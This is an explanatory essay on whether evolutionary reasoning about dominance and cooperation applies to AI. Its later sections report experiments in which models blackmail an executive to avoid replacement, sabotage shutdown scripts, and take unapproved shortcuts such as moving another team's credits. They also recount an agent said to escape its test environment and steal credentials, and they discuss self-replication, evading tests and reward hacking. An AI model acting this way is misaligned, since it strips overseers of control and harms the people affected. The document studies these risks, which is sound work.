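Because cancer can stop an animal reproducing, selection between animals favours defences against it. Elephants have about 20 copies of a gene that helps stop damaged cells multiplying, while people have one. The defences are weaker in old age, when there is little reproduction left to protect. Cells within a tumour can also help one another at the body's expense, and *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* considers which of Nowak's mechanisms might explain this.

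### Fighting and backing down

Selection can also preserve a mixture of aggression and restraint. In 1973 Maynard Smith and George Price used game theory to explain why animals often settle disputes without serious injury. In their game, later known as the hawk-dove game, two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove threatens but retreats if its opponent attacks.

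Suppose the prize is worth 4 and an injury costs 10. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning 4 or losing 10, so each averages −3. A hawk that meets a dove gets 4 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, each wins half the time without a fight, for an average of 2. If p is the share of hawks in the population, the average payoffs are:

Hawk: −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p

Dove: 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p

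Hawks and doves do equally well when p is 0.4. If there are fewer hawks than that, hawks do better and become more common. If there are more, hawks meet one another so often that doves do better. The population therefore settles at 40 per cent hawks, or with each animal acting as a hawk 40 per cent of the time. Everyone then averages 1.2, less than the 2 they would get in a population of only doves. But a population of only doves wouldn't last, because the first hawk in it would average nearly 4.

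As long as an injury does more harm than the prize is worth, the share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the harm from an injury. If the prize is worth 4 and an injury does 40 units of harm, only 10 per cent would be hawks. If an injury does less than 4 units of harm, hawks would take over completely.

The game assumes that the animals are equally strong. If one instead has an 80 per cent chance of winning, a fight is worth 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 to it and −7.2 to its opponent. The stronger animal should therefore fight and the weaker one should give way. This helps to explain dominance hierarchies, in which animals that have learned who usually wins can avoid many fights.

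### Power among people

People gain status in two main ways, dominance and prestige, according to the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White (2001). Dominance rests on fear, while prestige is respect that others freely give to someone whose skill or knowledge they value. In a 2013 experiment, Joey Cheng and colleagues asked small groups of strangers to agree on which items would be most useful for surviving on the Moon. People had more influence over the decision if the others in their group rated them as dominant or prestigious.

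Status has probably helped men to leave more descendants. In 2016 Christopher von Rueden and Adrian Jaeggi combined results from 33 non-industrial societies and found a modest link between men's status and their reproductive success. The link was about as strong among hunter-gatherers as among farmers. Selection may therefore have favoured a desire for status, but people can satisfy that desire by being good hunters or healers as well as by giving orders.

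Many forager bands have no rulers. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) argued that some people in these bands do want to dominate, but the others stop them. In reports from dozens of small-scale societies, he found that people acted together against anyone who became too bossy. They criticised or ridiculed him, ignored his orders, moved away, and in extreme cases killed him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, in which the followers dominate the leader. Among the !Kung of the Kalahari, Richard Lee found that people made fun of the meat a successful hunter brought home. One man explained that this was because a hunter who became too proud might one day kill somebody.

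Weapons probably make this kind of levelling easier, since even the strongest man can't defend himself against several armed people while he sleeps. In the hawk-dove game, a coalition makes it riskier to act like a hawk. However, the foragers anthropologists have studied may not be typical of prehistoric ones, because many lived on poor land near farmers and states. Some foraging societies were also very unequal. On the north-west coast of North America, people who caught and stored huge numbers of salmon had hereditary nobles and slaves.

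The first states appeared more than 5,000 years ago, after people had taken up farming. Robert Carneiro suggested in 1970 that they arose where mountains, desert or sea surrounded the good farmland, because people defeated in war had nowhere else to go. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali (2022) found that complex hierarchies tended to develop where cereals had a large advantage over roots and tubers, and not simply wherever land was productive. Rulers can easily seize and store grain, but cassava can stay in the ground until a family needs it and rots soon after harvest. Both explanations concern how easily people could escape a would-be ruler or keep their food from one.

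States and empires spread too quickly for genetic change to be the main explanation. This suggests that people with much the same inherited motives can live as equals or under an emperor, depending on their circumstances. Conquest has also required large-scale cooperation. An emperor depends on thousands of soldiers and officials who aren't related to him, and may lose power if they stop obeying.

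Accumulating wealth does not always lead to more descendants. As countries have become richer, their people have generally had fewer children, so a desire for wealth can persist after it has stopped helping people to reproduce.

### What favours each

Since selection acts on relative reproductive success, neither accumulation nor cooperation is its general product. It tends to favour accumulation when:

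- there are resources that nobody is using, or that rivals will take first
- an organism can store a surplus or turn it into offspring
- the extra effort doesn't shorten its life or expose it to much danger
- others can't easily resist, punish it or leave.

It tends to favour cooperation when:

- those who receive help are relatives, or likely to return it
- others can find out who has cooperated and treat them accordingly
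- cooperators mostly interact with one another
- the members of a group can reproduce only if the group succeeds, or lose out when other groups do better.

Many of these conditions can hold at the same time. An ant colony whose workers cooperate almost perfectly may use that cooperation to raid its neighbours.

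## Do lessons from evolution apply to AI?

Natural selection explains why animals compete for food, territory and mates. AI systems have no ancestors that competed this way, and several scientists have concluded from this that AI would not want to rule over anyone. Others reply that a machine can have reasons to seek power without inheriting a desire for it, or that competition between developers already subjects AI to a kind of selection.

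### Where the wish to dominate comes from

In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in our evolutionary history. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors win status, and status helped them reproduce. But intelligence is only a means to a goal. Natural selection built the goal of survival into animals' nervous systems, and AI never went through that process. Zador and LeCun pointed out that female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. Both sexes are highly intelligent, so something else must explain the difference, and they suggested testosterone.

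The psychologist Steven Pinker, quoted in *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016), complained that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He has also joked that we already know of an advanced intelligence without the urge to conquer, namely women. The philosopher Maarten Boudry repeats the joke in an essay for Human Progress, but adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. Those are two of the five instrumental goals on Bostrom's list, so an intelligence with no interest in conquest could still resist shutdown.

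Bostrom would accept that intelligence doesn't supply goals, since that is close to his orthogonality thesis. The disagreement is about what happens once an intelligent system has a goal. In an online debate about Zador and LeCun's article, Russell imagined giving his coffee robot a button that disables anyone about to switch it off. If the chance of being switched off is 1 per cent, and nothing else can go wrong, pressing the button raises the robot's chance of success from 99 to 100 per cent. The robot's best policy is therefore to press it, even if it has no survival instinct.

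LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee, and that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. A penalty for harming people would change the robot's choice if it exceeded 1 per cent of the coffee's value. Russell replied that Facebook, LeCun's employer, had already given a powerful system the wrong objective, maximising clicks. By this stage, the argument was about how reliably designers choose objectives and had little to do with evolution.

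Language models also make it harder to say that AI has no evolutionary past, because although they didn't evolve, they learned from human writing. In one test, a model blackmailed someone to avoid being replaced. Boudry attributes this to its training, saying that the model was continuing a story as its human sources would. He still thinks the result is a good reason not to give today's agents unrestricted access to people's email and bank accounts.

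### Goals that last only as long as a task

Boudry thinks the coffee example depends on two meanings of the word "goal". An animal's goals persist across situations and rest on a deep impulse to stay alive. A chess program's goal is confined to one game, or even one move, and no chess program resists being switched off just before it delivers checkmate. He recommends giving every AI system goals that apply only while it is running and that people can change at any time. Designers might also reduce a system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown.

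*What Does AI Want?* (Boudry, 2026) adds the researcher Eric Drexler's point that many AI products are loose collections of models that start up for a brief task and then disappear. There may therefore be no lasting individual with an interest in surviving.

The chess program is a weak test of this argument. It can only choose moves and represents only the board, so it can't represent an off switch or do anything about one. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich distinguish such programs from systems with "situational awareness", meaning an understanding of what they are and how they affect the world. They note a common expectation that developers will have strong incentives to build systems with this awareness.

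Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, an agent has to keep a plan and return to it after setbacks. Its goal may still be conditional in Boudry's sense, because it came from a user and ends with the task. But the task is long enough for the agent to benefit from more computing power or from avoiding interruption. A group of short-lived models can also pursue one goal for weeks if each reads the previous one's notes.

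Readers of Boudry's essay raised the case of an agent running on OpenAI models that escaped from its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. By one reader's account, it stole credentials and repeatedly moved its control channels over a weekend without human help. The reader called this functional self-preservation, but it might instead have been persistence at an assigned task. Researchers could tell these apart by cancelling such an agent's task and seeing whether it still tried to stay running. If it did not, Boudry would be right that its goal was local, but that local goal would still have led it to take access it had not been given.

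His proposed rule about resistance is also limited, because developers can withhold reward during training only for resistance they detect. Some users will also want work with no natural end. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, expects people to move from giving AIs tasks like improving a page layout to giving them tasks like finding new ways to make money.

### Are developers breeding AI or is it evolving?

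Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues that selection may give AI selfish traits even if nobody intends it. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information at others' expense, whether or not it has any such aim. His argument begins with three conditions for natural selection, from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Individuals differ from one another, as AI systems do in their abilities and goals.
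- Later individuals resemble earlier ones, as when developers build a new model from an old one or copy a rival's methods.
- Some variants spread more than others, as popular products do.

These conditions don't determine which traits will spread. The Price equation, which Hendrycks cites as the central equation for the evolution of traits, makes this clear. If copying is exact, it reduces to:

Change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) / w̄

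Here z measures a trait, w is the number of copies a system leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. Suppose half of all AI systems resist replacement (z = 1) and half don't (z = 0). If each resister leaves three copies and each of the others leaves one, the covariance is 0.5 and w̄ is 2, so the share of resisters rises by 0.25, to 75 per cent. If customers dislike resisters, and each resister leaves one copy while each of the others leaves three, Lewontin's conditions still hold but the share of resisters falls to 25 per cent.

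Hendrycks therefore has to explain why selfish systems would leave more copies, and he gives several reasons. A system that is tightly integrated into a company's daily work is harder to switch off, so it will tend to last longer. A system that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. Competition can also make developers accept risks they would rather avoid. He imagines military leaders who see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they give their AI more autonomy, but are certain to lose a war if they don't. He thinks this has been happening in a milder form for decades, as developers moved from programs whose rules people could inspect, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to neural networks, which are more capable but harder to understand.

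Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but reply that dog breeding meets them too. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from reproducing. They argue that what matters is who controls reproduction. Wild animals choose their own mates, whereas people decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard. GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by competing with other models and making slightly altered copies of itself. They argue that blind selection reliably produces selfishness, while selection by people with foresight can produce whatever those people want.

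They say that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might breed AI to kill. They also claim only that markets can select for safety, not that they always do. Airlines became safer while competing for passengers, partly because of regulation and partly because accidents ruin reputations. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

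People who buy an AI system may not notice that it is deceptive, and the harm may fall on others, whereas a plane crash is obvious to the passengers and puts them at risk. Boudry and Friederich name two further differences. AI has a much wider range of uses than aircraft or nuclear reactors, which makes its failures harder to anticipate, and its designers often can't explain how it works. They reply to the second point that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genes, although their crops sometimes turned poisonous.

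Another objection is that an AI might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that this explanation of selfishness is circular, because the AI must already be selfish to want to hide them. Their reply is fair against a purely evolutionary argument, but an agent could also acquire the motive by reasoning about its task, as Russell's robot does. Their paper does not cover instrumental convergence.

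Testing can also leave hidden faults as a larger share of those that remain, even if no system intends to hide them. Suppose developers test 1,000 systems, of which 100 behave selfishly in tests and another ten do so only in conditions that the tests don't cover. If the developers remove 95 of the 100 and none of the ten, selfish systems fall from 11 per cent of the total to under 2 per cent. Domestication has made selfishness rarer, but the tests can't detect it in two thirds of the selfish systems that remain.

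Szathmáry raised related worries with Viktor Müller and Luc Steels in a 2026 paper on "evolvable AI". They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control copying, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which nobody does. Farmers select animals for traits such as the taste of their milk, which don't affect how easy the animals are to control, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), replies that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters without becoming harder to control. This reply has the same weakness as his earlier chess example, because nobody selected those programs for understanding people or computer networks.

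Müller and his colleagues also point out that when a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are public, thousands of people can alter and copy it. Some will select for models that hold users' attention or evade filters. Boudry says this is still breeding, and compares it to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. He adds that breeders with different tastes should produce different kinds of AI, as dog breeders have produced different kinds of dog. This makes a single selfish type less likely, unless some trait, such as being hard to remove, helps systems spread under nearly every breeder.

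In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses has about a 90 per cent chance of never appearing in 10,000 tests, but would occur about 10,000 times in a billion uses. Boudry agrees that this is a risk, but says breeders have always selected for what they could see.

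Evidence from actual products could help settle the dispute. Hendrycks's argument would be stronger if, among equally useful systems, those that were harder to replace or better at hiding faults stayed in use longer. Boudry and Friederich's would be stronger if developers consistently removed such traits and later models also showed them less in tests the developers hadn't trained for. Boudry cites improving scores on alignment tests, which favour his side, but the example of the 1,000 systems shows why scores on familiar tests can't settle the dispute.

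### If AI systems copied themselves

Boudry concedes that AI systems that copied themselves without supervision could become something like feral animals, which descend from domesticated ones that escaped and bred by themselves. He expects that, after enough rounds of variation and selection, such systems would resist being switched off. He would probably ban self-replicating agents, but expects some to escape eventually, by accident or because somebody releases them.

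Evolving AI could be hard to eliminate. Müller and his colleagues expect imperfect attempts to remove it to favour versions that evade removal, just as incomplete antibiotic treatment leaves the most resistant bacteria to multiply. They also cite tests in which AI systems have already copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this isn't yet evolution, which would also require copies that differ in ways they pass on, and enough generations for the differences to matter. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, since a model that can't reproduce alone might do so with the right tools.

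Boudry doesn't expect feral AI to destroy humanity. Computer viruses and the defences against them have been adapting to each other for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He expects obedient AI systems to help hunt down the feral ones. A reader of his essay added that feral dogs keep many of the traits people bred into them, so a feral AI might stay fairly docile, at least for a while.

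The comparison with parasites is reassuring only if AI continues to need people. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies too, but prehistoric people didn't depend in the same way on the large animals they hunted to extinction. Boudry mentions those extinctions as an exception and replies that feral AI would face domesticated AI as well as humans. His forecast therefore depends on the domesticated systems being loyal and at least as capable as the feral ones.

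### Would a far more capable AI cooperate with people?

Repeated dealings, the ability to punish cheats and mutual need all help to sustain cooperation. People and AI systems can already deal with each other repeatedly. In *Playing Against the Machine* (2026), people played a repeated game with ChatGPT in which each side could cooperate or defect. Cooperation averaged 45.3 per cent without communication and 81.2 per cent when the players could exchange messages beforehand. ChatGPT's opening move was the same either way, so the improvement in the first round came entirely from the human players. But neither player could overpower the other, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one side is much stronger.

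Hendrycks thinks reciprocity will last only while people have something to offer. He points out that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, because ravens can do little for us in return. Direct reciprocity can work only if the chance of another round is above c/b, according to Nowak. Here c is what an AI gives up to help a person, and b is what the person's help in return is worth to the AI. If c is 1 and the AI becomes so capable that human help is worth only 1.1, the chance of another round must be above about 0.91. If human help is worth less than 1, no amount of repetition is enough. However, a more capable AI might also give up less by helping, so cooperation could remain worthwhile even if human help were worth very little to it. If c falls to 0.01 and b to 0.1, the chance of another round only has to be above 0.1.

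This calculation leaves out theft. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) includes it in a game where people produce either a large amount of zinc to sell or only enough to live on. A vastly stronger AI then chooses whether to trade with them, rob them or ignore them. The game is played only once, so the AI has no future dealings to protect. If people have produced a large stock, the AI takes everything. If they have produced little, it doesn't rob them, because it gains more by trading on credit or leaving them alone. Even a vast advantage in strength therefore doesn't guarantee theft. But this result assumes that the AI gains too little from robbing poor people, and they are safe only because they have little to steal.

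At present, people can punish an AI system by switching it off or retraining it, and AI needs people to build chips and run power stations. Both protections would weaken if AI systems learned to avoid punishment and robots took over the physical work. Hendrycks thinks other routes to cooperation are no more promising, because people and AI systems aren't relatives, and a group made up only of AI systems would outcompete a mixed group whose human members added nothing.

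He does expect reciprocity and kinship to work among AI systems themselves. Copies of the same model resemble one another far more closely than human siblings do. This could be bad for people, because AI systems that cooperate well would be a stronger opponent if their interests conflicted with ours.

It could also protect people. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", a coalition of AI systems and humans that would stop any single AI from seizing control, much as Boehm's foragers restrained would-be rulers. This can work only if no member is stronger than all the rest combined. If three systems have strengths of 4, 3 and 3, the weaker two can restrain the strongest, but with strengths of 7, 2 and 1 they can't. The AI systems must also not join forces against people. Hendrycks would therefore keep the coalition dependent on humans, but expects competition to work against this, since AI systems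 could do many things more efficiently without humans.

Unequal partnerships exist in nature. Most reef-building corals contain algae, which get shelter and the compounds they need for photosynthesis. The coral gets as much as 90 per cent of the organic material the algae make. Mutual need has kept this partnership going without giving the algae an equal share.

### Intelligence that grows by joining together

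Some researchers regard cooperation as how intelligence usually grows. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, develops this idea in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* He draws on the biologist Lynn Margulis, who argued that cells evolved in large part through organisms merging into more complex ones (Harvard Gazette, *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial*, 2025). He extends her argument to computation and treats the evolution of life, the appearance of brains and the development of AI as stages in one process, which he calls computational symbiogenesis.

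According to the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, Agüera y Arcas's group has found more cooperation among learning programs that model one another than classical game theory would suggest. The host who introduced a talk on his book *What is Intelligence?* (2025) took his message to be that life on Earth doesn't generally work through one species dominating another.

This history is good evidence against the idea that greater intelligence comes only from winning fights. It is weaker evidence that humans and AI will get along, since parts that cooperate can still form a whole that attacks outsiders, as cells do in a lion and ants do in a colony. A program that models others well could also use that ability to deceive them. Whether it cooperates depends on its goals and what it can gain without cooperating.

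The biologist Paul Rainey has studied whether humans and AI could become a single unit on which selection acts. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* suggests that this would require little more than devices that affect how many children people have, keep adapting to their owners, and pass their contents on to the devices the children inherit. According to a statement from the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft about Rainey's later work with Michael Hochberg, many of life's major transitions produced more stable forms of organisation but involved a loss of autonomy. Mitochondria are an example. If people merged with AI on similar terms, humanity could permanently lose control of its future even without conflict.

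## What have experiments on AI systems found?

Language models have no body to regulate and no evolutionary past, so neither instrumental convergence nor homeostasis obviously describes them. Researchers have tested them in two ways. Some gave a model a quantity to keep near a target and checked whether it stopped when it had enough. Others threatened to shut a model down, or blocked the permitted way of finishing a job, and watched what it did.

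### Keeping a quantity near its target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested two models from 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, on four tasks made up almost entirely of numbers. At each step the model read the current state, a separate score for each goal and a full record of its earlier moves, then replied with one or two whole numbers. Each model played each task ten times, for 100 steps each time.

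The simplest task was to keep one quantity near its target while random changes pushed it up or down. Each model could only add to the quantity, so it had to wait when the level was too high. Both models mostly succeeded.

Both models had runs that went badly wrong when they had to manage two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for 41 steps and then kept adding to the second quantity, which finished 227 above its target. In another, the additions kept growing, and the second quantity finished 10,978 above its target.

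A model maximising its total score would have stopped adding units much earlier. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but once a quantity was more than 10 units from its target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the gap. At step 99 of the worst run, it added 325 units and ended the step 10,984 units above target, gaining 325 points and losing nearly 110,000.

In the third task the model harvested a resource that regrew. If the stock is P and the model takes h, the next stock is (P − h + 1)^1.1, up to a limit of 20. A full stock can supply 5 units at every step forever, because (20 − 5 + 1)^1.1 is about 21, which is above the limit. GPT-4o mini sensibly let the stock fill up, but at the end of one run it was still taking only 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation. Claude 3.5 Haiku took so much that it slowed the regrowth.

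In the last task, models divided 10 units per step between two goals. Each extra unit given to a goal was worth less than the one before, and there was a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku began with a fairly even split, shifted towards the first goal one unit at a time, and then gave it everything for the last 90 steps, finishing with totals of 1,076 and 154. At the final step, 10 units would have earned about 6.3 points on the neglected goal and 0.9 on the favoured one, even before the penalty. When the researchers added a hint about balance, the models did better but still sometimes failed.

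Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble those of a runaway optimiser. They suggest that a model may fall back on maximising when it is unsure, or that training which adds scores together may have taught it to neglect some goals. Alternatively, they suggest, the model may start copying its own recent outputs and stop following the instructions.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose's logs fit fairly well with the model copying patterns in its earlier moves. In the worst run, the additions mostly rose by fives (20, 25, 30, 35), eventually reaching 325. In the run that went wrong after 41 steps, the model's additions to the second quantity fell one at a time from 10 to 3 near the end and then stayed at 3, which is unexpected behaviour for a maximiser. A system trained to continue text might well extend a number sequence once it had started one. Pihlakas and Kuriakose gave the model the full record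 of moves partly to expose this kind of weakness, since the tasks could be done without that record. Running the same tasks with only the current state would test the copying explanation directly.

The paper doesn't report how often each failure occurred, and some runs went well from start to finish. Both models are much weaker than current ones. But the experiment shows that a model can understand a bounded goal, meet it for dozens of steps and then abandon it. That is a problem for Pihlakas's own proposal to make AI safer with homeostatic goals, because writing such a goal into the instructions doesn't guarantee that the model will keep pursuing it.

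### Sharing a lake and staying alive

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had language models manage a shared resource in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024). In one of their simulations, five agents fish the same lake, which holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. At the end of each month, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. The agents can therefore each take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, which grow to 50, too little for another catch of 75.

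All but the most capable models failed to sustain the resource, and even the best did so in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents did better when they could talk to one another, and when the researchers prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone fished as they did. Piatti and colleagues attributed the collapses mostly to the models' failure to work out the long-term effects of their catches, which would mean the agents overfished more from poor foresight than from a desire for more fish.

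Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami (2025) tested survival more directly. Their agents used up energy and died when they ran out. They could gather food, share it, reproduce or attack each other. When food was plentiful, they shared and reproduced. Under extreme scarcity, the strongest models attacked in more than 80 per cent of cases. When the researchers told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a patch of deadly poison, compliance fell from 100 to 33 per cent.

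Masumori and Ikegami concluded that training on huge amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits. But the simulation also closely resembles a survival game, and human writing about such games often describes characters who fight over food and avoid poison. A model could reproduce that behaviour without having a drive to continue existing.

### Threats of replacement

The best-known experiment on self-preservation is *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. They tested 16 models from several companies in fictional office scenarios. In one, a model handling a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers designed the scenario so that blackmail was nearly the only way to prevent the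 replacement, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

Some models still resorted to blackmail in a version of the experiment where their replacement would pursue the same goal. Russell's coffee robot has no reason to protect itself if another robot will fetch the coffee. The result counts against the simplest instrumental explanation, that a model protects itself only so that its task gets done, but it doesn't show whether the models valued their own survival or were doing what a threatened character would do in a story.

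Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, ran a simpler test. A model worked through a series of maths problems until it received a message that requesting the next one would shut down its computer. Several models sabotaged the shutdown program so that they could continue, up to 97 per cent of the time in one condition. Some did so even after being told to allow the shutdown.

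Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment, mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers used a strict definition of compliance, under which the model had to ask for the next problem immediately. Their results depended heavily on what they told it:

| Situation | Model complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told beforehand to allow a shutdown | 84% |
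| Told that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Told the same, and that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Not all of the 93 per cent of runs that failed in the first situation were sabotage, because the model often tried to hand in its answers early or save its work. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three situations, over 500 runs each.

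Google DeepMind's researchers concluded that the model had two conflicting instructions and that it was unclear which took priority. They saw little evidence of a survival drive, since a threat to wipe the model made no difference once the priority was clear. Palisade had found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without always ending it. The Google DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in their own version of the test and found that it worked less well than their own wording. Palisade's researchers also think the models were mainly trying to complete a task, so the two groups disagree less than they might seem to.

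In the online discussion, a reader objected that instrumental convergence predicts exactly this. On his reading, the model's reasoning identified shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task, and the model complied only because it gave explicit instructions priority. One of the researchers replied that narrow convergence, in which a model avoids shutdown because of its current task, is different from a general self-preservation tendency that training might have produced. He thought narrow convergence and ordinary instruction-following explained everything they had seen. The reader answered that narrow reasoning was what worried him, because a more capable model would apply it to more tasks.

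The models interfered with an off switch more during a task than after it, as an instrumental account predicts. But confusion about conflicting instructions would produce the same pattern, because the conflict also disappears when the task is done.

### Shortcuts in ordinary work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to separate these explanations by testing ten models on realistic, undramatic office tasks. The seven tasks included covering a shortfall in a cloud-computing budget and submitting a job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. The researchers wrote eight versions of every task, varying factors such as whether the rules forbade the shortcut and whether it helped. They ran each version three times per model, for a total of 1,680 runs.

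The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Google models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, accounted for 57 of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. A uniform drive shared by every capable model would not produce such an uneven pattern.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising shortcuts from 4 out of 210 runs (about 2 per cent) to 37 (about 18 per cent). In one of these runs, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, moved 500 credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5, in the same situation, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

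In two versions of the experiment, the rules permitted the shortcut. The models took it in about 8 per cent of runs when it was useful and about 0.5 per cent when it was useless. Since permission was the same in both, usefulness seems to have made the difference. Raising the stakes to critical had no effect on the rate, and adding a threat to the model's existence lowered it by half a percentage point.

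Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues take this to suggest that usefulness for the task at hand is part of the cause, but not to show that agents with very different final goals would all seek the same things. They saw no sign of coherent planning against people's wishes. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, 13 of 18 runs with a blocked route ended in a shortcut. Reminding the model of the policy cut this to four, as did giving it an approved way to report that it was stuck. A real office could easily provide both.

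The tasks were short, and no real money was at stake. There were also few cases. If a safeguard halved the usual rate of 2 per cent, the researchers would expect about two cases in 210 runs instead of the four they had seen, and could not distinguish that drop from chance.

### Are the models playing a part?

Boudry explains the blackmail by suggesting that a model trained on thousands of stories about rebellious machines may simply be continuing one. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter makes the broader argument that we can learn more about people than about language models from tales of AI acquiring a will to survive.

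Gefter opens with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television, and calls it wildly misleading. In Harari's account, GPT-4 couldn't solve one of the visual puzzles that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a person online and claimed to have poor eyesight. GPT-4 did produce the lie, but it had no web browser, and a researcher carried out its commands by hand.

One explanation for a model's failure to comply with a shutdown message is that it interprets the situation as a test and acts accordingly. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, in a third of the runs where Gemini did not comply at once, its output raised the possibility that the message was part of the puzzle. There were fewer failures after Gemini had been told to allow a shutdown, but its output raised this possibility in 89 per cent of them.

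Other results fit this explanation poorly. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said it thought the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said it was being tested. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, and the model took the shortcut in one of those. A model might suspect a test without writing it down, so the true number may be higher.

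The other explanation is that the model imitates people without thinking about tests. A University of California study, as reported by Fortune (2026), offers some support. It found that models acted to keep other AI models running, and did so more when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human writing to protect others. Saving another model rarely helps a model finish its own task, so imitation explains this behaviour better than instrumental reasoning does.

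Imitation of fiction explains less of the models' behaviour in the office tasks. If the models were imitating fiction, a threat to their existence should have made their behaviour more dramatic, and it didn't. Even if they were imitating fiction, the behaviour would not be harmless, because a system that copies fictional blackmailers still sends the blackmail letter.

### How training changes the behaviour

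Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, so it seems the most likely stage of training to teach a model to value whatever helps it get those results. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 points in its training. Each time, they gave it the same 76 written scenarios about matters like avoiding shutdown, copying itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. A second AI model, GPT-4o, judged whether each answer contained reasoning of this kind.

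| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which of two answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, such as solutions to maths problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this training gradually narrowed the model towards the kinds of reasoning that earned rewards. The figure also fell in a version of the model more than four times as large, from 35.5 per cent at the first stage to 22.4 per cent at the last. Harmful wording in some of the scenarios didn't explain the pattern.

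The exact figures are uncertain. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 69 per cent of answers overall, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The researchers also cut answers off at a fixed length, so if the model's reasoning grew longer during training, more of its later answers may have ended before it reached a plan. The model also only wrote about copying itself and did not actually do it.

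Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that more reinforcement learning always means more power-seeking. What the training rewards seems to matter a great deal. *Anthropic Deliberately Trained an Extremely Misaligned, Reward-Seeking AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Anthropic tested a much worse case. Its researchers trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus with large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks where it could earn rewards by exploiting loopholes. They considered this a plausible picture of what might happen if a company made no serious effort to prevent cheating.

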